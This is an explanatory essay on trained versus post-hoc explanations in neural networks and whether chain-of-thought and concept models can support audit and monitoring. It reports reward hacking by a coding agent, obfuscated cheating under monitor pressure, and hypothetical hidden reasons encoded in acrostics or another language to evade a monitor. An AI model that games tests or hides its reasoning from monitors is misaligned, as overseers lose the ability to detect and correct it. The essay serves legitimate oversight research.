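# Explanations built into training and explanations used for audit

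## What it means to build an explanation into training and to audit with one

Neural networks turn an input into an answer through a very large number of arithmetic operations, which nobody can follow by reading them. One response is to train the network so that part of its work takes a readable form, such as a set of named features, a highlighted passage or a paragraph of reasoning. This readable part is a built-in explanation if the training objective shapes it. An analyst computes a post-hoc explanation from a finished model, without changing the model.

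Developers often add a built-in explanation because it improves performance. For instance, they first had language models write out their reasoning because this made the models better at hard problems, and later thought of reading that text for oversight. That later use is an audit, in which someone reads the explanation to find out whether the model's behavior has an undisclosed or unacceptable cause. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, distinguishes between checks before release, monitoring of a model in use and investigation of incidents. An explanation can serve as evidence in any of these.

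Explanations have to meet different standards in training and in audit. Suppose a network that grades knee x-rays has learned to rely on a marker that one hospital's machines print in the corner of the image, because that hospital treats the worst cases. In training, a layer of clinical concepts succeeds if it raises the network's accuracy. But the network can be accurate on test images while relying heavily on the marker, because test images from the same hospitals carry it too. Evidence is useful to an auditor to the extent that it reveals causes the developer did not expect, such as this marker, which nobody thought to put on the list of concepts.

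### Three kinds of built-in explanation

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts from the input and then predicts the answer from those concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one to identify birds, using 11,788 photographs of 200 species with labels for 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing color and beak shape. They took an ordinary network, resized one layer to have one unit per attribute, and added a loss that pushes each unit toward its label. The species prediction then depends on the photograph only through those 112 scores. In a concept intervention, a user overwrites a score, for example to mark the wings as black, and sees how the predicted species changes. The constraint reduced accuracy somewhat on birds, where the jointly trained version misclassified 19.9% of test photographs, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.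 On a second task, grading arthritis from knee x-rays, it did slightly better than the ordinary network.

A rationale is a highlighted part of the input, or a short text, given as the reason for an answer. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a model to predict star ratings from beer reviews and to pick out the words each rating is based on. For a review that gave five stars for appearance, the rationale is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The model's generator selects words, and its encoder predicts the rating from those words alone. Training used no human rationales. The training objective penalizes each selected word and each break in the selection, which favors short, continuous phrases. About 96% of the words selected for appearance fell in sentences that human annotators had marked as about appearance.

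Chain of thought is the text a language model writes before its answer or action. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a coding agent that had to repair a small repository so that its tests would pass. The agent wrote that the tests checked only a certain function, that a genuine solution would be hard, and that it could "fudge" the result by making a function called verify always return true. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. A separate language model, used as a monitor to flag misbehavior, caught the case during training. The readable reasoning was a by-product, because this kind of training rewards results and lets the reasoning take whatever form helps.

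### Faithfulness, plausibility, legibility and monitorability

An explanation's plausibility is how reasonable it seems to a human reader, and its faithfulness is how well it reflects what produced the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating the two, using the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will take it for the model's reasoning and act on it. Such explanations are easy to produce, since a text generator trained on human-written explanations will learn to write plausible ones, with no guarantee that they are faithful.

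Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although every highlight misstates which words mattered. A measured benefit to users therefore doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Human graders can't judge faithfulness by inspection either, because a person who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that even designs reputed to be interpretable by construction need proof that they are. Researchers rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results can vary across tasks and models.

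Legibility is whether a given reader can understand the explanation. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) score it from 0 to 4, separately from coverage. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Encoding good reasoning in a cipher sharply lowered its legibility score, but under their rubric an unreadable text can still get full marks for coverage if decoding it would reveal every step. Deleting paragraphs lowered coverage but often left the remaining text readable. A legible explanation can also be wrong, since a reader can follow a confused argument.

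Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a specified property of the model's behavior from the explanation. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, make the idea testable by requiring that the class of monitors be specified and that the monitor beat a baseline on held-out test cases. Official usage is wider, since AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also counts actions, outputs and any other available evidence. A system could therefore remain monitorable in AISI's sense after its written reasoning had stopped being informative.

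### Faithfulness with respect to a property

Taken literally, faithfulness asks for too much. Baker and colleagues point out that only the full set of a network's internal activations could represent its entire reasoning process, and that nobody knows how to say what the true process was. They therefore tie the definition to one property of the output, which they write as v. For the coding agent, v might be whether the submitted code cheats the tests. An explanation z is faithful with respect to v if z contains all the information relevant to predicting v. In statistical terms z is a sufficient statistic for v. One way to write this, with h standing for everything else in the model's computation, is

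$$P(v \mid z, h) = P(v \mid z),$$

so that someone who has read z would predict v no better after being given the activations as well.

Under this definition, an explanation is faithful only with respect to a particular property. A page of reasoning could contain everything relevant to whether an agent cheats on tests and nothing about whether it treats two job applicants alike. An auditor therefore has to name the property first, which is awkward when the purpose is to find causes nobody expected. In practice, the property has to be fairly broad ("does this code get around the tests?") so that it covers many methods the auditor didn't foresee.

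The definition also doesn't require the explanation to cause the answer. If a model settled its answer entirely in its activations and then wrote an accurate account of how it did so, the account would count as faithful even though deleting it would change nothing. Li and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the content of a reasoning step to be present in the activations and to contribute causally to the output. Which definition is better depends on the use. A complete account is enough to predict a model's behavior, but correcting a model by editing its explanation, as in a concept intervention, requires the explanation to contribute to the answer. Experiments that edit the reasoning and look for a change in the answer don't adequately test completeness. As Baker and colleagues explain, if half the work happens in the text and half in the activations, editing the text will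 change the answer but won't show how much the text left out.

### Why a monitor fails

Baker and colleagues describe a hiring model that compares the resumes of Sally and Tim, finds Sally better qualified, and recommends Tim because Sally is a woman. A monitor that understands only English has to determine whether the decision was sexist. If the model writes its real reason in English, the monitor succeeds. If the model writes it in French, the monitor misses it even though it is in the text. If the model leaves it out, nobody could recover it from the text. The model might even write an innocent English justification whose first letters spell out the real reason. That text would be faithful by the definition above, but it would mislead anyone who read it the normal way.

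These failures look alike to an auditor because in each case the monitor does not raise a flag. When a monitor predicts v accurately, the explanation must be faithful with respect to v and legible to that monitor. If another monitor fails on the same texts, it failed because they were not legible to it. But if every monitor tried so far fails, the information may be missing or may be in a form that none of them could read. Nobody can try every possible monitor, so failures alone never prove that an explanation is unfaithful.

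Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, put this on a formal footing. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, and Y the property of interest. They define the uplift δ as the accuracy an ideal monitor gains from reading Z in addition to X, and prove that

$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\, I(Y; Z \mid X)},$$

where I(Y; Z | X), the conditional mutual information, measures how much Z tells a reader about Y beyond what the prompt already does. If that quantity is zero, reading the reasoning is useless. If it is large, the bound guarantees nothing, because it describes a monitor that knows exactly how the agent's reasoning leads to its outputs and how to judge them.

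A real monitor falls short of the ideal in two ways. It may misread how the reasoning connects to what the agent will do, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap. The term refers to the monitor's poor model of the agent, not to facts missing from the text. The monitor that cannot read French, for example, has a large information gap. A monitor may also misjudge the property even when it knows the output, which they call elicitation error. They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem at present, because current language models are poor at writing in hidden codes.

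Li and colleagues found what looks like a clear case of this. They gave a jury of three OpenAI models security analyses written by another language model, DeepSeek-14B, along with the code, the full reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer. The jury labeled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect, and matched the human labels 42% of the time. Answering "correct" every time would have scored 53%. The jury accepted one analysis that described an impossible memory overflow. The overflow depended on a length-counting function stopping early at a null character, but the copying functions stop at the same character. The jury's material was complete and readable, and an independent expert with the same material agreed moderately well with the original human labels.

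A monitor's success can also mislead. In a second study by Li and colleagues, models answered factual questions with and without a hint attributed to an authority, and a monitor correctly identified the answers that the hint had changed. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the reasoning may have contributed nothing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) accordingly lists added value over watching actions alone as a separate condition. The other conditions are that the model needs written reasoning for complex work, that the reasoning is in readable language, that it is faithful, and that the monitor catches harmful behavior when the reasoning shows it.

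These conditions hold less well in the newest systems. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks how much models can do without writing any reasoning and how well they can control what they write. It concludes from these imperfect proxies that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their chain of thought. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports, based on tests of models before release, that several of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening.

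### The training objective

Most methods for building in an explanation minimize a sum of two terms. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, give the general form, which in simplified notation is

$$L_{\text{task}}\big(f(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \lambda\, L_{\text{exp}}\big(e(x),\, \tilde e\big).$$

Here f(x) is the model's answer to input x, y is the correct answer, e(x) is the model's explanation, and ẽ is a target explanation, usually supplied by people. The number λ sets how much the explanation counts. In the bird classifier, ẽ is the list of attribute labels, and Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01; as λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network. The beer-review model has no ẽ, so its second term scores the length of the selection and the breaks in it. The same scheme applies to language models, though they usually learn from rewards instead of losses.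 λ is zero under outcome supervision, which rewards only the final result, and positive under process supervision, which rewards or penalizes the intermediate reasoning. When Baker and colleagues used process supervision to penalize suspicious reasoning, their agent kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

The task loss depends only on the model's answer. Two bird classifiers that give identical answers on the training photographs have identical task losses, even if one uses the wings and the other uses the water in the background. If the model computes its answer from the explanation, the task loss also affects the explanation, but only by favoring information that improves the answer. This is one way a concept score comes to include information beyond the concept it is named for, a problem known as leakage.

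The explanation loss depends only on the explanation and its target, so it doesn't measure whether the answer came from the explanation. Koh and colleagues trained a control model that predicts attributes and species side by side from shared layers. It had the lowest species error of all their models, 16.2%, but overwriting its wing-color score has no effect on the predicted species because no path runs from one to the other. The bottleneck version has that path because of its architecture, not its loss. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes that researchers judge such models by how accurate their answers are, how accurate their concepts are, and whether the answers improve as a person supplies correct concepts. The standard objective trains directly for both kinds of accuracy but has no term for the response to corrections, which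 is the measure that bears on whether the model uses its concepts properly.

Another difficulty is that someone chose the target ẽ in advance, so it contains the reasons the developer already had in mind. If a model relies on something else, an explanation that includes the extra cause matches the target less well than one that omits it, and so has a higher explanation loss. With a fixed list of 112 bird attributes, an explanation cannot mention water at all, because the list has no entry for it.

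Dembinsky and colleagues measured how much such training brings a model's explanations closer to a human target and how much it reduces the model's reliance on shortcuts. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts that predicted the type of garment: a colored square in the corner, a matching background, or a tint over the whole image. The target explanation was the outline of the garment. Training methods that acted on the explanation itself raised its agreement with that outline by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer predicted the garment by at most 1.6 points. Methods that used the same outlines to alter the training images, chiefly by showing the network the garment alone, raised accuracy on those images by up to 4.8 points. Agreement with the human target was a poor guide to what the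 model relied on, even though the explanations were maps computed directly from the network's gradients.

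## Three views on whether a trained explanation can be trusted

Researchers who want to use a model's explanations for oversight hold roughly three views on how training affects those explanations. On the structural view, a readable structure inside the model is the best basis for oversight, because the model has to work through it and people can correct it. On the hands-off view, an explanation is evidence only while training doesn't reward its appearance, so developers should keep some explanations out of the training objective even if performance suffers. On the trainability view, the effect depends on what training rewards, and developers can train an explanation to be informative to an auditor. The structural view comes mostly from work on classifiers and on chains of small models, while the hands-off view comes mostly from work on language models that write out their reasoning.

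### The structural view

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to explaining an opaque model with a second model that imitates its predictions. If the second model matched the opaque model exactly, nobody would need the opaque model, so the explanation has to be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the opaque model on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, and a reader looking at one case can't tell whether the explanation is right.

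Even close agreement would not show that the two models use the same information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin answers that COMPAS may well use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data, so the linear model could use race to reproduce scores that COMPAS computes without it.

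Her alternative is a model that serves as its own explanation. She describes an interpretable model as one "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain, and she holds that no single definition can serve every field. One of her examples is a short list of rules for predicting arrest within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, where they are about as accurate as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors into account. CORELS searches for the list f that minimizes

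$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) \neq y_i\big] \;+\; \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f),$$

where the first term is the share of the n training cases that f gets wrong and size(f) is the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

This objective has the same two-part form as those that train a built-in explanation, but its second term measures the model itself. The rules produce the predictions, so there is no separate explanation that could stop matching the model. A stronger preference for short, readable rules during training therefore doesn't make them less faithful. Anyone who reads the list can see every factor that decides the outcome and notice what is missing. Rudin suspects, for example, that many judges who use COMPAS don't know that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge, which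 they could see if the model were transparent.

Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretability must reduce accuracy, at least for structured data with meaningful features. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could read the models, they were able to correct problems in the data and discard false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. She proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey, restates the proposal so that the deployer would have to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. A weaker version would only require organizations to report how accurate interpretable methods are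 on the same task.

Images are harder, because a single pixel means nothing to a reader. Rudin discusses a network for reading x-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which appears in images from one type of equipment. She writes that an interpretable model would have exposed the problem. That is right for a rule list, since the word would have to appear in a rule. Whether it is right for a network that reads pixels depends on what form the interpretable part takes, and Rudin grants that interpretability is much more difficult to define for images.

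The concept bottleneck model is one answer to this difficulty. Koh and colleagues begin with a radiologist who wants to know whether a model saw a bone spur in a knee x-ray, and whether it would still predict severe arthritis if it had not. With an ordinary network, an analyst can train a probe, a small model that reads a concept from the network's activations. Koh and colleagues call such interpretations "suggestive but fraught". A probe can show that the network registers a narrow joint space, but not that this affected the grade, and it is unclear how to edit the activations to change only that concept. A bottleneck model allows this edit, which is called a concept intervention. If the supposed bone spur is really a flaw in the image, the radiologist can overwrite the model's score for it. Her correction also shows what the grade would have been without the bone spur.

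Koh and colleagues say an intervention is valid only so far as the model's scores match the true concepts, which they check by measuring concept accuracy on images held out from training. They note that a model can pass this check by using a shortcut that also works on the held-out images. Training both parts of the model together can also cause leakage, where the score labeled "bone spur" reflects other information useful for the prediction as well as bone spurs. The guarantee is weaker than a rule list's because the part that turns the image into scores is still a deep network that nobody can read.

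In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organization that built an AI research assistant, extended the structural argument from single predictions to long tasks. They point out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work without having seen similar telescopes succeed, because it followed a well-understood plan and consisted of well-understood modules. They want AI systems to earn trust in the same way. For example, to find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, a system would clarify the question, search for papers, check whether each study was a randomized trial with a low risk of bias, discard the weak studies and combine the rest. Developers would train the model for each step on human demonstrations or feedback about that step alone.

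They give two reasons. Some of the most important questions, such as the effects of a policy over decades, don't produce outcomes soon enough to train on. Training on outcomes also rewards whatever raises the measured result, and a capable enough system might find it easiest to do that by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. People may be able to avoid that failure if they understand the role of every component and have good reason to think that each one fills it. Stuhlmüller and Byun call this "safety by construction". Keeping the opaque computation between readable steps small also leaves a system less room to hold extensive knowledge that its overseers lack.

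They acknowledge that end-to-end training could undo even a careful division of a system into components. MuZero, a system that learned Go, chess and shogi, has a component that looks like a model of the game. But training adjusts all of MuZero's components together to maximize reward, so this one need not represent the game in a way a person could interpret. A developer can almost always raise a given metric by training the whole system on it, but in their words this "messes with the meaning of the components". They hope that one component of a process-based system could reject any change that would blur another's role. A reader of the post doubted that anyone would build in such a rule, since the people running a deployed system would be under strong pressure to optimize for results. According to another comment, those people would have a reason to include it, because a system trained only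 on outcomes may misbehave in conditions it has not met before.

This concession brings Ought closer to the hands-off view than its slogan suggests. A readable structure protects the overseer only as long as developers don't optimize the final result through it, including after the system is in commercial use.

### The hands-off view

Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the core of the hands-off view in *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." If developers train a model not to set off a detector for bad reasoning, the training favors better reasoning, but it also favors bad reasoning that the detector misses.

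A small calculation shows how both can happen at once. Let an agent cheat in a fraction b of its attempts, and let a monitor that reads its reasoning catch a fraction r of the cheating without ever flagging honest work. If developers discard every flagged attempt and train on the rest, the share of cheating in what remains is

$$\frac{b(1-r)}{1-br}.$$

With b = 0.4 and r = 0.9, cheating falls from 40% of attempts to about 6%. But the monitor, which used to catch 90% of the cheating, catches none of what is left, so an auditor who relied on it would conclude that the agent never cheats. Baker and colleagues make the same point about rejecting flagged answers, and add that reinforcement learning doesn't hold the proportions of undetected cheating and honest work fixed. If undetected cheating is easier to learn or earns more reward, its share can grow as training continues.

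The argument so far explains why pressure on an explanation is harmful, but the hands-off view also needs a reason to think that an explanation is informative without that pressure. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations, provides one. It compares two ways of getting a language model to write out its reasoning. A user can ask an ordinary chatbot to think aloud, but training has already shaped everything the chatbot writes to look helpful and harmless. A reasoning model learns to write its reasoning under outcome supervision, which shapes the text much as it shapes the network's activations, only insofar as this leads to better answers. The text can therefore contain things that training penalizes in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

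Their second premise is that in a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models, information about each token passes upward through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer again only if the model writes it down as text, so a long enough sequence of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues also observe that models trained on human writing tend to use such text much as people do. They conclude that on sufficiently difficult tasks a model must use its chain of thought as working memory, which people can understand by default. This is itself a structural argument, since they trust the text partly because the architecture leaves no other route, just as Koh and colleagues trust concept scores.

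The argument does not cover easy tasks. A model that could finish a task without writing anything may still tend to write down its reasoning, but training could remove that tendency without making the model worse at the task. Korbak and colleagues call this case propensity, and they call the case where the model has to write out its reasoning necessity. They think many of the most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying itself out of a company's computers, would require enough planning to fall under necessity, but they leave open whether all of them would.

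They also hold the hands-off view with reservations, treating keeping pressure off the reasoning as a default that good evidence could override. Process supervision, they write, could make models reason more safely and let people supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. They think developers might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if process supervision dramatically improved alignment, and they warn that a firm commitment to preserve today's chain of thought could rule out more effective safety measures.

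### The monitorability tax

A developer who keeps explanations out of training has to deploy a slightly weaker model, or spend more to run one, so that the model's reasoning stays useful for detecting misbehavior. Baker and colleagues call this a monitorability tax.

They list three reasons a developer might want to train the reasoning directly. First, users like to see the reasoning, and text shown to users has to comply with the company's policies. A model considering a request for a dangerous chemical, for example, may write down harmful details before deciding to refuse. Second, training against a monitor may make a model more capable and make it appear better behaved. Third, long reasoning is expensive, so penalizing length saves money, though it leaves a monitor less to read. A developer can easily meet the first need by having a second model write a summary for users and leaving the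 original text alone. There may be no such substitute for the gains in capability or the savings in computation, so a developer who leaves the reasoning untrained may have to give them up.

Baker and colleagues considered training against the monitor for a while and stopping before the model learns concealment, which might avoid most of the tax. To know when to stop, a developer needs a measure of misbehavior that doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. They had one because they had built tasks that were vulnerable to a simple kind of cheating a program could detect. Complex tasks in varied domains may have no such measure, so they suggest that it may be safer not to train against the monitor at all.

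Rudin would deny that making a model readable generally makes it perform worse, but her strongest cases use tables of meaningful features. Ought concedes that in vision and language, systems with a readable structure lost to end-to-end training and remained much worse. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) proposes dividing a language model's capabilities among separate modules. It estimates from similar approaches that the loss of capability would be equivalent to only a few percentage points of cost. The design limits this loss with shared modules, which let the system combine knowledge from several domains, but the paper lists the risk that dangerous capabilities end up in them, where the separation could fail.

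*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracked small reasoning models through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and found only a weak and variable relationship between capability and monitorability. In mathematics, the two rose together for one model and moved in opposite directions for another. So a more capable model isn't necessarily less monitorable. But these correlations don't measure the tax in Baker and colleagues' sense, which is the benefit a developer gives up by not training the reasoning directly. Measuring that would require comparing the same model with and without such training.

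### The trainability view

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea, which the hands-off view can suggest, that reasoning is a reliable record until someone interferes with it. They regard the chain of thought as one more intermediate representation that a network learns in order to produce its output. Its contents depend on the pressures that shaped it, as they do for any learned representation, even though being in English makes it look like a complete account of the computation. One such pressure is training for correct answers, which doesn't reward a model for preserving distinctions that matter only to a monitor. They cite earlier findings that models leave out influences on their answers, justify decisions after making them, and fail to mention reward hacks.

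They describe monitoring as a problem of transfer, in which a network learns a representation for one task and someone else wants to use it for another. How well this works depends on whether the first task happened to preserve what the second one needs. On this account, the hands-off view has a real advantage because the reasoning it protects has not been selected for concealment, but that reasoning has not been selected for completeness either.

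If what the reasoning contains depends on the reward, the natural response is to choose a better reward. Penalizing suspicious-looking reasoning encourages the model to leave things out. Anwar and colleagues instead reward reasoning that carries information about the output. Their objective is the conditional mutual information I(O; Z | X), where O is the whole output, X is the prompt and Z is the reasoning. They don't tell the model which behavior a monitor will look for, and because the reward involves no monitor, it doesn't give the model a particular one to evade. This matters because auditors want to find problems they have not anticipated, and nobody could label examples of those in advance.

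An inequality makes the appeal of this objective clear, and also its limit. If Y is any property that can be determined from the prompt and output, such as whether submitted code cheats, then

$$I(Y; Z \mid X) \;\le\; I(O; Z \mid X).$$

The left side limits how much an ideal monitor can gain from reading the reasoning. Maximizing the right side raises the upper limit on the left side for every such property at once, including properties nobody has thought of, but it doesn't guarantee more information about any particular one. In principle, the reasoning could come to predict the wording of the answer very well and still contain no information about the cheating.

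A model could also score well by inventing a private code, such as an innocent justification whose first letters spell out the real reason. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a penalty when training changes which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning, so that words can't easily acquire new meanings. They also want to keep training from making the model better at selectively hiding its reasoning, but they say no training objective can guarantee this. They present their method as an additional stage that extends the current practice of shielding reasoning from direct pressure. Baker and colleagues had already suggested that developers might one day use a similar approach, training on proxies for faithfulness or legibility.

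Espinosa Zarlenga defends the trainability view for concept-based models, starting from the fact that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model can't reliably classify an animal as a reptile if its list has no entry for scales. The developer can accept poor accuracy, give up on concept models, or let some information outside the named concepts reach the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga recommends the third option, provided that the extra information stays separate from the part of each concept that a person edits, and calls the result benign leakage. Developers can encourage it by rewarding correct answers when the model receives the true value of every concept, which directly trains how the model responds to correction.

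The resulting explanation is partial because it doesn't name everything that determined the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that experts often explain their own decisions only in part, and that a strictly confined model would be much less accurate and its explanation just as partial. Critics who call leaky models uninterpretable usually don't specify a measurement that could prove them wrong. These are good arguments for building models that are accurate and easy to correct, but they are weaker as arguments about audit. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may make it easier for a model to exploit spurious shortcuts, but sets the concern aside as a general problem of neural networks. The hospital marker on the knee x-rays is such a shortcut, and the purpose of the audit is to find it.

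### Where the views part

One dispute is over whether a readable structure limits what the model can use. A rule list does so completely. A concept bottleneck forces everything through its concept scores, but each score is a continuous number and can carry information beyond the concept it is named for. Koh and colleagues also consider adding a side channel from the image straight to the answer when the list of concepts is incomplete. They note that a user could then no longer cleanly change one concept, because the side channel might also carry it. In a language model, only reasoning too long to complete in the activations has to go through the text. Korbak and colleagues warn that newer architectures can do long reasoning in continuous internal states instead, which would remove even that constraint. Someone who holds the structural view will see every way around the readable structure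 as a defect, while Espinosa Zarlenga would keep some of them and control what information they carry.

The views also differ on whether a model comes to act on the human-looking reasons it gives. Ought's plan depends on models doing so, since each component is supposed to do its step roughly as its human demonstrators did. Yudkowsky thinks this is unlikely for powerful systems. "Words only trace our real thoughts," he writes, and he argues that a system can't learn the thinking beneath them by imitating what people write, because that thinking appears in no dataset. Korbak and colleagues expect models to keep using language in a human way by default, but think that much more reinforcement learning on outcomes could make the reasoning drift away from readable English, because outcome rewards don't favor legibility. Such drift would be a problem for the hands-off view, because leaving the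 reasoning alone avoids teaching a model to conceal things but doesn't keep the text readable. A developer who wanted to restore readable English would have to apply training pressure to the reasoning.

Nobody has established how much training pressure on a model's reasoning does damage. Yudkowsky's argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Baker and colleagues found that a limited amount of training against a monitor was beneficial, and they suggest that developers might safely supervise one part of the reasoning and leave the rest free. Korbak and colleagues list the permissible kinds and amounts of pressure as an open research question. The question matters because no realistic training process leaves the reasoning untouched. Even a developer who only repairs the flawed tasks that a monitor discovers leaves in place the flaws that models exploit without mentioning them.

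Whether training can create audit value depends partly on what audit value means. Yudkowsky argues that training acts on outputs that developers can observe, and that nobody knows a general way to instill a particular inner property or verify its presence. This is a serious obstacle if an auditor needs the model to be candid in some deep sense. Anwar and colleagues require only a statistical relationship between the reasoning and the output, which they can estimate from the model's own probabilities. This partly answers the objection, but the estimate covers only the prompts tested. A model could satisfy the objective elsewhere and still behave differently in rare, high-stakes situations.

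The three camps would also disagree about whether anyone would notice the damage. Baker and colleagues think developers often could not notice it on realistic tasks, because they would have no separate test for cheating. Davies and Bearman are more hopeful. They want developers to publish a chain of indicators, one for each condition that monitoring depends on, so that the earliest failing indicator shows where monitoring first broke down. They don't claim that their list of conditions is complete, but every failure they found in the literature violates at least one.

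With concept models, the same measurement can support opposite conclusions. Espinosa Zarlenga found that a leaky model predicted the named concepts almost as well as a strictly confined one (93.7% versus 93.9% on a standard score), and takes this as a sign that leakage need not make a model less interpretable. A critic could answer that the score can't detect leakage, because it measures only whether the named concepts are right, not what other information their values carry. To decide between these views, an experimenter would have to plant a hidden cause in the training data and see whether people reading the explanations could find it.

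## Concept bottleneck models and information that bypasses the concepts

The way a developer trains the two parts of a concept bottleneck model partly determines how much information a concept score can carry beyond its concept. The concept encoder g turns an input x into one score per concept. The label predictor f turns those scores into an answer, so the model computes f(g(x)). The explanation loss for these models is a concept loss, which measures how far the scores are from the true concepts c.

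Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using it alongside the task loss. In independent training, the developer fits g to the true concepts and separately fits f to predict the answer from the true concepts, so f never sees one of g's scores until the model is in use. Sequential training fits g in the same way and then fits f to the scores that g produces. Joint training adjusts both parts together to minimize

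$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big),$$

where y is the correct answer and j runs over the concepts. Only joint training lets the task loss change the concept scores.

| Training | Bird species error | Knee x-ray error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

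The knee figures are root-mean-square errors on a four-grade scale of arthritis severity, for models trained with ten clinical concepts. On birds, joint training closed most of the gap to the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues attribute this to its being free to modify the concepts in ways that help the task. No such modification showed up in the standard check, where the jointly trained model got 3.1% of bird attributes wrong, compared with 3.4% for the other two.

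Koh and colleagues then simulated an expert who replaces concept scores with their true values. On knee x-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model did best when the expert corrected all ten concepts, because its label predictor had learned from true values. On birds, the expert had to correct several groups of attributes before accuracy rose much. The bird results are optimistic because the simulated expert never made a mistake and every bird of a species had the same attribute labels.

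One jointly trained x-ray model with λ = 0.01, which gave the concepts very little weight, made slightly larger errors after the expert replaced its concept scores with the true values. Koh and colleagues concluded that task accuracy and concept accuracy together are not enough to predict how a model will respond to correction.

### How a correct concept can reveal the answer

A small invented example shows how correct information can make a model worse. Suppose a concept c and an answer y are each 1 half the time and are independent, so knowing c says nothing about y. The encoder can see both in the image, and it gives the concept one of four scores:

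| True concept c | Answer y | Concept score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Rounding the concept score at 0.5 gives the correct concept value every time. But the label predictor receives the unrounded score, so it can learn that 0.9 and 0.3 go with y = 1 while 0.7 and 0.1 go with y = 0. It then predicts y correctly every time, even though the concept itself is useless for predicting y.

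Suppose a user replaces the score with the concept's true value, 0 or 1. If the label predictor treats 1 like 0.9 and 0 like 0.1, it predicts y = c, which is right half the time. No other rule could do better, because the concept's true value contains no information about y. Label accuracy therefore drops from 100% to 50%, even though the model always identified the concept correctly. A user who saw a score of 0.7 and confirmed that the concept was present would change a correct label prediction to an incorrect one.

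Joint training favors such scores. With cross-entropy, a common loss for yes-or-no predictions, the four scores have an average concept loss of 0.23, compared with zero for scores of exactly 0 and 1. Revealing y lowers the task loss by 0.69, so the leaky scores give a lower total loss whenever λ is below about 3. A larger λ only makes the leak harder to see. Scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01 reveal y equally well, and their concept loss is so small that they still lower the total loss until λ reaches about 46.

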